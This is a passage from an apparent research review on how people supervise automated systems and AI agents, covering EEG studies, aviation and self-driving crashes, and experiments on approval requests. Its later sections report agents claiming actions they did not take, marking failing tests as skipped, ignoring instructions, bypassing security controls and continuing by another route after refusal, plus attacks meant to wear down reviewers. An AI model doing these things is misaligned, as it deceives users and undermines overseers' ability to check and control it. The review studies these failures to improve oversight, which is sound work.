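The researchers had expected the simulator's errors to produce a larger early negative signal and a larger later positive one. The main analysis did not show the early difference, but a follow-up analysis at one electrode did, with an average negative peak of −3.2 microvolts after errors and −2.5 after correct choices. Contrary to their expectation, the later positive voltage was lower after errors than after correct choices, between about 530 and 610 milliseconds after the arrow appeared. When the researchers analysed the two difficulty levels separately, this later difference appeared only for the easy layouts.

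The study also measured the strength of brain rhythms at different frequencies. Theta activity, at 4 to 8 cycles per second, tends to increase when people need to control their thoughts and actions or detect an error. This activity was stronger after the simulator's errors than after its correct choices, from about 160 to 450 milliseconds after the arrow appeared. This result agrees better with earlier laboratory work than the voltage results do.

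To see how supervision changed over time, the researchers compared the first two blocks of trials in each session with the last two. Theta activity after the simulator's choices was weaker in the last two. When the researchers analyzed errors and correct choices separately, the drop was significant only for errors. Theta activity differed between errors and correct choices only in the first two blocks. The paper does not report a direct test of whether the drop was larger for errors, so the evidence that responses to errors in particular faded is weaker than the evidence for an overall drop.

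Participants' average sleepiness also rose during a session, from 3.7 to 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 9, and their average boredom rose from 4.1 to 6.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Changes in low-frequency alpha brain activity (8 to 10 cycles per second) were less consistent. Researchers often take an increase in alpha activity as a sign of lower vigilance. In this experiment, low-frequency alpha fell during the first half-second after the simulator's choices, but rose shortly afterwards when the choice was correct.

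Somon and colleagues suggest that weaker theta could become a warning sign that a supervisor is no longer monitoring properly. But participants judged the manoeuvres just as accurately at the end. The researchers acknowledge that people may have got used to the task and needed less effort. They also left manoeuvres that participants misjudged out of the EEG analysis, so the experiment cannot show whether theta was weaker when people overlooked an error.

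Supervisors of real autopilots would probably do worse than these participants. Somon and colleagues chose the high error rate to get enough data for the EEG analysis, and acknowledge that it made the task less realistic. Someone who expects four manoeuvres in ten to be wrong has good reason to check every one, unlike someone whose machine fails once in a thousand manoeuvres. The task also prompted participants to judge each manoeuvre and stopped the aircraft while they did so, whereas supervisors usually have to decide when to check while the system keeps running.

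The results show that people can detect errors well without any control over the machine, since participants' clicks only restarted the simulation. If a lack of control always made people careless, they should have caught far fewer errors. However, the experiment did not measure how much control participants felt, and some may have felt involved because they judged every manoeuvre. It also did not test whether they could have corrected the errors they found.

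### Air France Flight 447

Supervisors can fail to notice and correct a failure in time when nothing warns them of it, as in two aircraft accidents that Kaber and Endsley describe. In the first, a Boeing 747 over the Pacific lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not notice until it could no longer do so. The aircraft then fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. In the second, a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed in Detroit in 1987, killing all but one person on board. The crew had not set the wing flaps for take-off, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them did not work.

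Ueda and colleagues cite the loss of Air France Flight 447 as a sign that operators may be unable to understand the situation and retake control when automation fails. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected. A co-pilot took the controls almost immediately but pulled the nose up too far. The aircraft climbed and then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

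In its 2012 final report, the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the crew never recognised the stall. The co-pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft by hand or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. The cockpit did not clearly show that the computers had detected conflicting speeds. The flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to steer, may also have led the crew to believe their actions were right.

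The stall warning added to the confusion. When the measured speed became very low, the computers treated the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The crew could have thought that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

A weak sense of agency explains little of this. If hours of automated flight had left the co-pilot feeling uninvolved, he should have responded slowly, but he took over almost at once. He struggled to understand the aircraft and handle it correctly, and the lack of training and the misleading displays explain that more directly.

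On the cockpit voice recording, the co-pilot who was flying said that he no longer had any control of the aircraft. By then it had already stalled and was not responding as he expected, so the feeling was largely accurate and came too late to have caused the stall. It could still have made recovery harder, because a pilot whose inputs don't have the effect he wants may stop looking for one that would work. The investigators could not test this, and the recording does not show how much in control the crew felt before the autopilot disconnected.

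### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a safety operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. It did not account for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk. When it detected that a collision was imminent, it delayed its response for one second, because Uber had designed it to avoid braking for false alarms. It alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

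The operator had looked down at a mobile phone repeatedly during the drive and looked back at the road only about a second before the crash. The board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because of the phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

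Unlike the crew of Flight 447, the operator did not notice the problem, because they were not paying attention. The alert then came too late for them to make up for it. Lack of driving skill probably mattered little, since braking earlier would have been enough.

A weak sense of agency might help explain why the operator was looking at a phone. Someone who does not feel that they are driving may feel less need to watch the road. But the operator could also have looked away out of boredom, or out of trust in a car that had driven the same streets many times without an accident. Investigators could use footage from a camera inside the car to work out where the operator was looking, but they had no comparable evidence of how much control the operator felt.

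The operator had considerable control throughout, because braking or turning the wheel would have overridden the system. A person can keep the power to prevent an accident and still fail to use it. If the sense of agency did play a part in Tempe, the operator would have felt less in control than they were, whereas the co-pilot's feeling of having lost control on Flight 447 was close to accurate.

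### Testing agency and error detection together

Berberian and colleagues assumed that pilots lose track of what a highly automated aircraft is doing because they don't feel that they are controlling its actions. But pilots could also feel less in control because they have already lost track of what it is doing.

One of their early experiments measured both the feeling of control and performance. Participants supervised a simulated robot that could reach a target and avoid obstacles by itself. If they thought the robot was not doing this well enough, they could change its speed or direction. The researchers varied participants' share of authority over the robot (30, 50 or 70 percent), the delay before it processed their commands (400 or 1,000 milliseconds), and whether the display showed the automation's commands.

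Participants' sense of agency depended on how much authority they had and how well the task went, but not on the delay or the display. Good performance may therefore strengthen the sense of agency, so a correlation between the two would not show that a sense of agency improves performance. The experiment measured overall task performance, which is different from how many of the robot's mistakes participants caught.

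The experiments on time pressure in military decisions also come close to testing whether a weaker sense of control harms oversight. They measured whether people followed an AI's bad advice, but participants were asked about responsibility instead of control. Le Goff and colleagues (2018) studied the sense of control in people who supervised an automated system that displayed messages about its intentions. Such messages also give supervisors useful information, so any improvement in supervision could come from that information rather than from a stronger sense of control.

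We found no experiment that measured both the sense of agency and the detection of unexpected machine failures in the same people while keeping their information the same, though one may exist. In 2022, Somon and colleagues still listed loss of agency alongside monotony, fatigue, low vigilance and complacency as possible reasons why monitoring declines. They could not tell which had caused the changes in their participants' brain activity.

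Researchers could adapt the autopilot simulator to find out. They could tell half of the participants that clicking "Error" will cancel a manoeuvre, and the other half that the computer only records their answers. If everyone saw the same display and nobody saw what happened after a click, both groups would have the same information. The researchers could then compare the groups' control ratings, missed errors and false alarms.

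People who believed they could cancel a manoeuvre might also try harder because more seemed to be at stake. The researchers would therefore need to vary the stakes separately, for example by paying some people in each group more for every error they caught. The agency hypothesis would be supported if people who believed they had control rated their control higher and were better at detecting errors than people in the other group on the same rate of pay.

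The experiment would also need far more participants than most studies of agency. If the simulator made mistakes in 3 percent of manoeuvres instead of 40, each person would see only nine errors in 300 trials. Missing one more error would lower a person's detection rate by 11 percentage points, so individual scores would be very imprecise. Raising the error rate would make the scores more precise but give people an obvious reason to stay alert, and the experiment would no longer test how they supervise a machine that almost always works.

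## Studies of people overseeing AI agents

People who supervise an AI agent usually decide for themselves when to read, test or stop its work, whereas researchers using a flight simulator can pause it and ask for a judgement on each manoeuvre. Recent studies of people supervising agents have counted the errors they miss, recorded how often they step in and asked what they think of working this way. The studies that counted errors did not measure people's sense of agency. At most, they measured how confident people were that the work was right.

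### Feeling careful, checking and catching errors

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. Perceived oversight is how well people think they evaluated the agent's work. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly they had checked the work and how confident they were that it met the requirements. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check the work, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements, running tests or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed an error that the researchers had planted. Needless changes to correct code do not count.

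The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some said they knowingly skipped checks when little was at stake. Others noticed only afterwards that they had been prompting and approving without thinking about the content. One recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". These interviews gave the researchers the idea of comparing obvious errors with ones that are easy to miss.

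In the experiment that followed, which included the billing task, each of the 36 participants wrote six short functions with the agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version was correct in one task, had a hidden error in another and had an obvious error in the third. Code with a hidden error passed the supplied checks, while code with an obvious error failed them, and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. After the first round, participants saw the results for their three solutions.

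The share of hidden errors that people fixed varied about ninefold between tasks, while their average confidence stayed within a range of 0.67 points:

| Task | Hidden error | Attempts that fixed it | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Merged back-to-back classes too | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped members who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
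| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Build a queue from a waiting list | Kept the first request listed instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up a member's charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

People's confidence may have been weakly related to their success, since it was highest for the billing task, where they fixed the most errors. But they were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the hidden error than when they had not. Their confidence averaged 4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second.

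People's ratings of their own thoroughness distinguished the two outcomes better, averaging 4.14 for errors they fixed and 3.49 for errors they missed. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden error and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People seem to have some idea when they are checking more carefully than usual. But they gave the ratings after the task, so finding an error may have made them feel thorough.

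### Checks that could not reveal the error

Most people did more than run the supplied checks. They made some further attempt to evaluate the code in 65 of the 71 attempts, but often in a way that could not have exposed the error. The 43 failures ended at different points:

| What happened | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| The person only ran the supplied checks | 6 |
| They checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
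| They tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the error but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Some participants also relied on the agent to check the code. One pasted in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases, and another asked it to write tests and then ran them. A participant who did better noticed that the supplied example for the tag task never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, tried an input that did, and saw the code fail.

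The categories depend on the researchers' judgement. A second person independently classified about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first 75 percent of the time. Logs also record little of people's silent reasoning. In the attempts that fixed the error, people spent 62 percent of the time without typing, compared with 43 percent in the others, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses, and heart and breathing signals with a watch, but none of these reliably distinguished the attempts that fixed the error from those that didn't.

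Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes on average, and unsuccessful ones took 5.8. Part of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference in search time was less than five minutes.

People fixed 28 percent of the hidden errors in the first round and 51 percent in the second. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks were relevant and they understood the results better. One participant said that learning about a failure had made them suspect a trap. Supervisors at work rarely receive a report of failures after three tasks, so the first-round figure may be closer to ordinary practice.

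Obvious errors did not seem to make people more alert overall. People fixed about four in ten hidden errors whether or not they had already met an obvious one in that round. But they fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after an obvious one, and only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A single correct task may have been enough to restore their trust, though the evidence is weak because the smaller group had only six people.

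### What people say they will check

Results are more reassuring when researchers ask people whether they would check an AI's work. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati had 56 people at an Italian technical university judge an AI's answers to questions about seven short videos, such as what someone did after holding a blanket. After each answer, participants rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. They then said whether, for a similar task, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the output, or leave the task entirely to the AI.

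Participants chose to check the AI's work in 59 percent of the 392 trials, to reject its help in 29 percent and to delegate fully in 12 percent. The odds that someone would choose a higher level of delegation were about 15 times greater when their trust was one point above their own average. But even in the 217 trials with a trust rating of 3 or 4, people chose to check the AI's work or reject its help 172 times, or about four times out of five. So high trust usually did not mean willingness to hand over the task.

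Delegation also rose over the session, without a matching trend in trust ratings. With each further task, the odds of choosing a higher level of delegation rose by a factor of 1.22, or about 3.3 between the first task and the seventh. Participants may have become used to the AI, learned the task or grown tired, but these explanations could not be separated in this study.

These choices were hypothetical. Nobody handed over any work, and saying "I would check" took no effort. Chiatti and colleagues therefore propose recording delegation as it happens, in a trace with three parts:

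D = ⟨s, o, r⟩

Here, *s* stands for the control handed over, *o* for the checking afterwards and *r* for the recovery of control. The researchers also propose recording time pressure, how competent the person thinks the AI is and how much is at stake. They have not yet built or tested such a system.

Suppose two programmers each ask an agent to write a whole function, and both rate their trust in it at 4. One runs the supplied checks and submits the code. The other tests a refund, finds that the total is wrong and rewrites the faulty line. Their trust and s are the same, but o and r differ, and only the second programmer's oversight was effective.

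A trace based on clicks would still not show whether a check was relevant. In the programming experiment, it would have recorded extra checking in 65 of 71 attempts, although only 35 produced test evidence that could have revealed the error. Someone has to judge relevance, and r can be scored only if someone knows that the agent was wrong. The trace also doesn't measure how much control the person felt, and participants in the video study were not asked about it.

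### Approving, interrupting and letting agents run

AI companies can observe what their users do, but they usually can't tell whether those actions were right. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code. Users with 750 sessions of experience let it run without approving any actions in more than 40 percent of sessions, about twice the share among new users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the period from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 percent among new users.

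Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every step but watch for times they need to intervene. This is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions would occur even if users watched no more closely, because someone who approves each action can object at the next request and has little need to interrupt. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who chose to keep using the product.

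An interruption does not necessarily correct an error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 percent of interruptions). In 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had received enough help to continue alone. An AI model sorted these reasons. The data do not show how many turns should have been interrupted, so it is unclear whether interrupting 9 percent of them is high or low.

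A later report, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), found that users approved 97 percent of requests to carry out individual actions but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented. The 97 percent figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the actions were probably safe to approve.

The company therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests.

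The testers had less to lose than ordinary users, since they were not working on their own projects. They may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The decline over a session looks like approval fatigue, but it could also arise if more of the later requests went to people who clicked quickly and were less attentive from the start. Anthropic does not say how often testers refused safe commands, and it published the results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic check. Still, these problems are unlikely to fully explain a refusal rate as low as 13.6 percent. Neither of the company's reports measured how much control people felt.

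### The failures users report and the burden of watching

Users' own accounts show what they have to watch for. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from the discussion site Reddit and used a language model to find those in which an agent had not carried out a task as the user expected. It identified 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. The most common were:

- running on without making progress (15.4 percent)
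- ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0 percent)
- departing from the expected course, such as an agreed plan (11.5 percent)
- reporting actions that the agent had not taken (10.3 percent)

In one post, an agent reported a change as complete although it had not updated one of the 15 files. In another, a user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. These failures are especially difficult for a supervisor because they make progress reports and test results less reliable, and people would use those to find other errors.

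The posts cannot show how common each failure is, since people tend to write about what annoyed or surprised them. The 73 experienced users in the follow-up survey also remembered failures poorly. Only about half described a specific example when asked for one. When the researchers showed them descriptions of failures, 13 of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology said they had experienced it, although nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

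Only 5 of 17 participants said that an agent had bypassed a security control, and only 1 of 14 said that one had exposed private information. These failures may be rarer than others, but participants generally reported more experience with failures they considered easier to notice, so some of the figures may be low because failures went unnoticed.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than did people who only thought it could happen, and they were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that they could cope with it. Or people who suffered badly from a failure may have stopped using agents, and so would not have been in a survey of frequent users.

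Evidence on how much work it takes to watch an agent comes from users' accounts, not from measurements of their time or workload. One Reddit user described "babysitting" most of an agent's actions, which made the job take several times longer than doing it without the agent. A survey participant threw away an agent's changes, made the fix by hand and has since read every change instead of relying on the agent's summary. That participant rated the failure as only slightly serious, which suggests that severity ratings leave out much of the work of fixing failures. The survey covered severity, how easy failures were to notice and willingness to delegate, but not the sense of agency.

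Correcting an agent can also give people more to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Some said that after asking for one correction they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed other parts. Others had found that redirecting an agent mid-task was unreliable, and one developer instead stopped the agent, rewrote the request and started again.

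### Felt control and authorship

The same interviews address how much control people feel more directly than the error-counting studies do. Several developers said they had little control over how an agent worked, even though they could restrict what it was allowed to do, write standing instructions and stop it. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was partly because developers relied on individual requests instead of standing instructions, and partly because other teams had set up the agents. The developers may also have been right, since they described agents that sometimes ignored instructions. The researchers did not measure the sense of agency with a scale or in any other way, so the developers' remarks cannot be compared with control ratings.

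Developers also described a weak connection to code they had not written. One said they understood the code only superficially because they had not created it, and had spent a long time working out how to change something as small as a font size. Another compared reviewing an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting. These complaints are mainly about missing knowledge, which a person might lack even if they felt strongly that the work was theirs.

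A weak sense of authorship did not always lead to light checking. In two cases, the amount of checking matched what was at stake. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would need to know exactly how the code worked to make decisions. Another let an agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design did not matter.

Other studies examine what people want to keep for themselves. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguished between how much work an AI should do, how closely they should stay involved and who should make the important decisions. They sometimes wanted to take part because they valued the activity itself. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied how trust varied with privacy, stakes and whether an action could be undone, among 20 people who knew chatbots but had little experience of delegating to agents. It selected them based partly on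 how much control they preferred to keep. These preferences differ from the control people feel while an agent is working.

Mittal and colleagues also cite research by Pochampally and colleagues in which users often felt regret when an agent went beyond what they had meant to allow, even if they rated the final result as successful. Regret does not measure agency either.

Didion and colleagues measured both binding and judgements of agency when people instructed a computer, but the computer only carried out a key press, and participants had no errors to catch. Researchers studying AI agents have counted errors carefully but have rarely measured whether people felt in control.

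### Reading the results as cues

One interpretation of these findings, based on cue integration, is that supervisors rely on a strong outcome cue, such as passing checks, because they rarely follow the long series of steps that would reveal an error. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never set out to read an agent's reasoning while it worked, and many treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Participants in the steering experiments also seemed to rely on the result when a computer hid their mistakes.

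None of these studies tested that interpretation, and the results have a simpler explanation. A passing test is some evidence that code works, whoever wrote it. It would also reassure someone reviewing a colleague's code, who wouldn't feel that they had produced the code themselves.

People also judged an agent's answers by the process that led to them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed 12 people using an agent that browses the web and displays a record of its steps. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. When another 12 people judged finished answers, those who accepted a wrong one often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. This second group found the fewest errors when the steps were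 displayed as a flowchart, which emphasized the process most.

A record of steps is closer to a feedback cue than to an outcome cue. It helps people find errors only if it is accurate and shows the relevant detail. One participant ordering a pizza believed the agent's record that it had added three items to the basket, although the browser showed only two. In a third study, again with 12 people, participants found errors faster with a new display but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than with the old display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence, so their studies do not show whether the displays changed anyone's sense of agency.

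### Missing expertise, time pressure and economy of effort

Lack of expertise explains part of the failure to catch errors. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17 percent of hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the direction is what one would expect. Beginners were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice at delegating does not seem to replace knowledge of the work. One interviewed developer had released a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and it all "looked legit".

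Participants fixed nearly twice as many hidden errors in the second round, although they did not become much better programmers within one session. In the first round, they were not using skills they already had, or were not directing them at the right risks.

Time pressure came up repeatedly in the interviews, and one user admitted accepting lower quality when rushed. It probably explains less of the results in the programming experiment, because participants could continue until they were satisfied, although some may have wanted to finish. In the military experiments, hurrying people did not make them more likely to follow an AI's bad advice.

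People may also check little because checking is rarely worth the effort. Suppose a careful review takes 10 minutes and always finds an error if there is one. If one output in 200 is wrong, finding each error takes 2,000 minutes on average, or about 33 hours. Skipping the review is then sensible unless an error would do more harm than losing that much time. In the programming experiment, half of the outputs that initially passed the checks were wrong, so finding each error would have taken only 20 minutes on average. Participants did not know this in the first round and may have brought habits that were reasonable in their ordinary work. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to need much effort. Users who reject many plans but few individual commands may likewise be putting their effort where they think it matters most.

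Wanting to save effort explains participants' light checking better than their high confidence. People who knowingly skip a check to save time should be less sure the work is right, but participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in most of the attempts that left a hidden error in place. Either they thought the passing checks were enough despite the warning, or they did not realise how little their own tests had covered.

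## Tests of ways to keep the supervisor in control

Designers can try to restore the cues that give people a sense of control, which automation weakens. A machine can announce what it will do next, show how confident it is, respond visibly to a person's actions, or ask for permission before it acts. Researchers have tested all four ideas. Some measured how much control people felt, while others measured how readily people accepted the system or how well they performed. Often one of these improved but the others did not.

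### Announcing the machine's next action

Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that machines should make their intentions clear. When two people work together, each feels more control over the shared result if they can predict the other's actions. AI is hard to predict because it learns its decision rules from data, and people often cannot understand those rules. Pagliari and colleagues therefore expect that displaying an AI's intentions will strengthen the supervisor's sense of control and so make the supervisor more willing to accept the system.

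An announcement of the system's next action partly replaces the intention cue, because the supervisor has the action in mind before it happens, even without having chosen it. This satisfies Wegner and Wheatley's condition of priority.

Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018), in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, ran two experiments in which people supervised a simulated aircraft. Before the system avoided an obstacle, it displayed the word "AVOID" with an arrow and marked its chosen direction on a circle. These messages improved performance and people's acceptance of the system. Pagliari and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the experiments, report that the messages also strengthened the sense of control, but Le Goff and colleagues' own summary of the benefits names only acceptance and performance.

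Later experiments at the same laboratory, Onera, suggest that announcements can also make people rely on a poor partner. In *Trusting Artificial Agents*, Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023) had 60 people play a cooking game with an artificial agent, trying to serve as many dishes as possible in 50 seconds. Half of the players could see what the agent intended to do. These players trusted the agent more, thought it contributed more and pressed fewer keys themselves, but their scores were no better (p = 0.37). Across all players, scores were higher when the person did more and lower when the agent contributed more, so leaving work to this agent was a bad strategy.

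Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari, in *Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation*, describe two follow-ups. In the first, 68 players could also hand items to the agent. Those who saw the agent's intentions handed over more items and trusted it more, but their teams scored significantly worse.

In the second follow-up, 100 players rated how much in control they felt. Seeing the agent's intentions made them feel more in control when a round went well and less when the cooperation was awkward, which suggests that the display made their sense of control more accurate. This would be more useful to a supervisor than a general increase. However, nobody in these games had to catch the agent making a mistake.

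Explanations of an AI's answers carry a similar risk. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which explanations could make people rely too much on AI unless they also made its answers easier to check. Pagliari and colleagues warn that explanation can come close to manipulation, and they do not want operators to accept a machine's proposals without question. But their theory treats greater acceptance as a benefit, which is true only if the proposals are sound.

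### Showing how confident the machine is

A machine that chooses for someone can also display its confidence level. This gives the person some basis for judging a choice they did not make, which may restore part of the intention cue.

*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) tested such a display with systems of low, medium and high accuracy. It analysed data from 34 of the 40 people recruited. On each trial, participants saw a cloud of dots drift left or right among randomly moving dots, and pressed an arrow key to avoid the cloud. On some trials they chose the direction themselves, and on others they had to press the key the system selected. On half of the trials, the system displayed its confidence in each direction. A sound followed each key press, and participants estimated the delay between the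 two. They also rated how useful the system was and how far they agreed with the choices it imposed.

| Accuracy of the system | Average underestimate of the delay (ms) | Usefulness rating | Agreement with imposed choices (1 to 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 159 | 45 | 4.9 |
| Medium | 146 | 55 | 5.7 |
| High | 127 | 67 | 6.3 |

Temporal binding was strongest with the least accurate system, which people found the least useful. Accuracy affected binding only when the system displayed its confidence (184 milliseconds with the least accurate system and 121 milliseconds with the most accurate). Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into the task when they could see that the system was unreliable, and that binding reflects this effort.

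Binding was weaker with more accurate systems. If it measured how much control people felt, a designer who wanted to strengthen that feeling should choose the least accurate system. The results also do not fit the idea that a stronger sense of agency makes people more willing to accept a system, because acceptance rose with accuracy while binding fell. The researchers did not collect control ratings, which might have shown a different pattern, because answering a question about control could have affected how people rated the system.

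Another result makes binding hard to interpret here. Without the display of the system's confidence, binding was stronger when the system chose (156 milliseconds) than when people chose freely (121 milliseconds). Berberian and colleagues had found the opposite in the aircraft experiment, where binding weakened when the machine made the decision.

The paper's abstract links the display to a stronger sense of agency, but the evidence for an overall increase is weak. The reported averages imply binding of about 150 milliseconds with the display and 138 without it, and the paper does not list this difference among its significant effects. The display had seemed more successful in an earlier experiment by the same group, *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022). Vantrepotte and colleagues reported that it helped restore people's sense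 of agency, while people reported putting less effort into the task. This could be a problem for oversight if people supervise less actively because they feel more in control.

The display did help people judge the system. On difficult trials, when people could see the system's confidence, they agreed with its choices more at each step up in accuracy. Without the display, their agreement differed only between the least and most accurate systems. When people chose for themselves, they were right 82 percent of the time with the display and 79 percent without it, but this improvement was significant only with the most accurate system. These are benefits for oversight, although participants could not refuse an imposed choice they disagreed with.

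### A response that changes nothing

A machine can strengthen the feedback cue by responding whenever the person acts. Nakashima and Kumada tested a response unrelated to control, a brief flash, in three experiments with 24 people each. In the first two, participants pressed a key to brake a moving circle, trying to stop it inside a square. In 90 of the 105 trials in each block, the computer stopped the circle at a random point near the square, whatever the participant did. Participants knew this would happen on some trials. The flash appeared in half of these automatic trials. Participants then rated how much they felt they had stopped the circle themselves, from 0 to 10.

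| What flashed | Automatic, no flash | Automatic, flash | Manual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The circle, when the person pressed the key (first experiment) | 5.82 | 6.08 | 6.80 |
| The circle, at random (first experiment) | 5.91 | 5.54 | 6.89 |
| The circle, when the person pressed the key (second experiment) | 5.07 | 5.51 | 6.47 |
| A square above the circle, when the person pressed the key (second experiment) | 4.97 | 5.16 | 6.25 |

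Flashing the circle in response to the key closed about a quarter of the gap in ratings between automatic and manual control in the first experiment and nearly a third in the second. A random flash lowered the ratings, and the effect of the flashing square was not significant. The flash did not change where the circle stopped, so better results cannot explain the higher ratings.

In the third experiment, participants controlled the circle on every trial and knew it. The flash made no difference, even when the brakes responded half a second late. Nakashima and Kumada suggest that people who know about the automation wonder whether the system stopped the circle, and that the flash makes this seem less likely.

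They also report that the flash most helped people whose ratings had fallen most under automation (r = 0.43). This correlation may be partly an artefact, because they calculated both the fall and the gain from the same no-flash ratings. Someone who happened to give low ratings on those trials would appear to have both a large loss from automation and a large gain from the flash.

The increase was small, but it is a warning for designers because people felt more control over something they had no control over. An AI agent that displayed "instruction received" after every message could have a similar effect, even if it ignored the instructions. A company that judged its interface by control ratings alone might mistake this effect for an improvement.

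Nakashima and Kumada warn that an illusion of control could make operators careless and cause accidents, and that designers who create one may be deceiving users. Pagliari and colleagues agree that such illusions raise ethical questions but think they might be worthwhile if they keep operators engaged. Neither group tested whether the illusions keep operators engaged. Ueda and colleagues recommend leaving operators a small share of control, which, unlike a meaningless response, still lets them affect the result.

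### Approval requests

An approval request gives people a decision to make just before the machine acts, so it should restore part of the intention cue. If the machine waits for the answer and obeys it, the request also gives them actual control. In the aircraft experiment, pressing a confirmation button preserved some of the feeling of causing the manoeuvre.

Agents may ask for approval too often and explain too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions went through automatically, for example because the user had turned off approval requests to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the request did not tell the user enough. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets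 the agent run any code hidden in the script. Because the study looked at cases where something went wrong, it cannot show how often approval requests prevented harm.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. Refusing a request does not always stop the agent. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the intended limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to wear reviewers down or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

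Hossain and colleagues tested whether better permission requests would help people judge an agent's actions. Each of 80 volunteers saw one of four kinds of request and judged 12 actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient was allowed and the file name looked harmless, but the agent had filled the file with raw invoice data several steps earlier.

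| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

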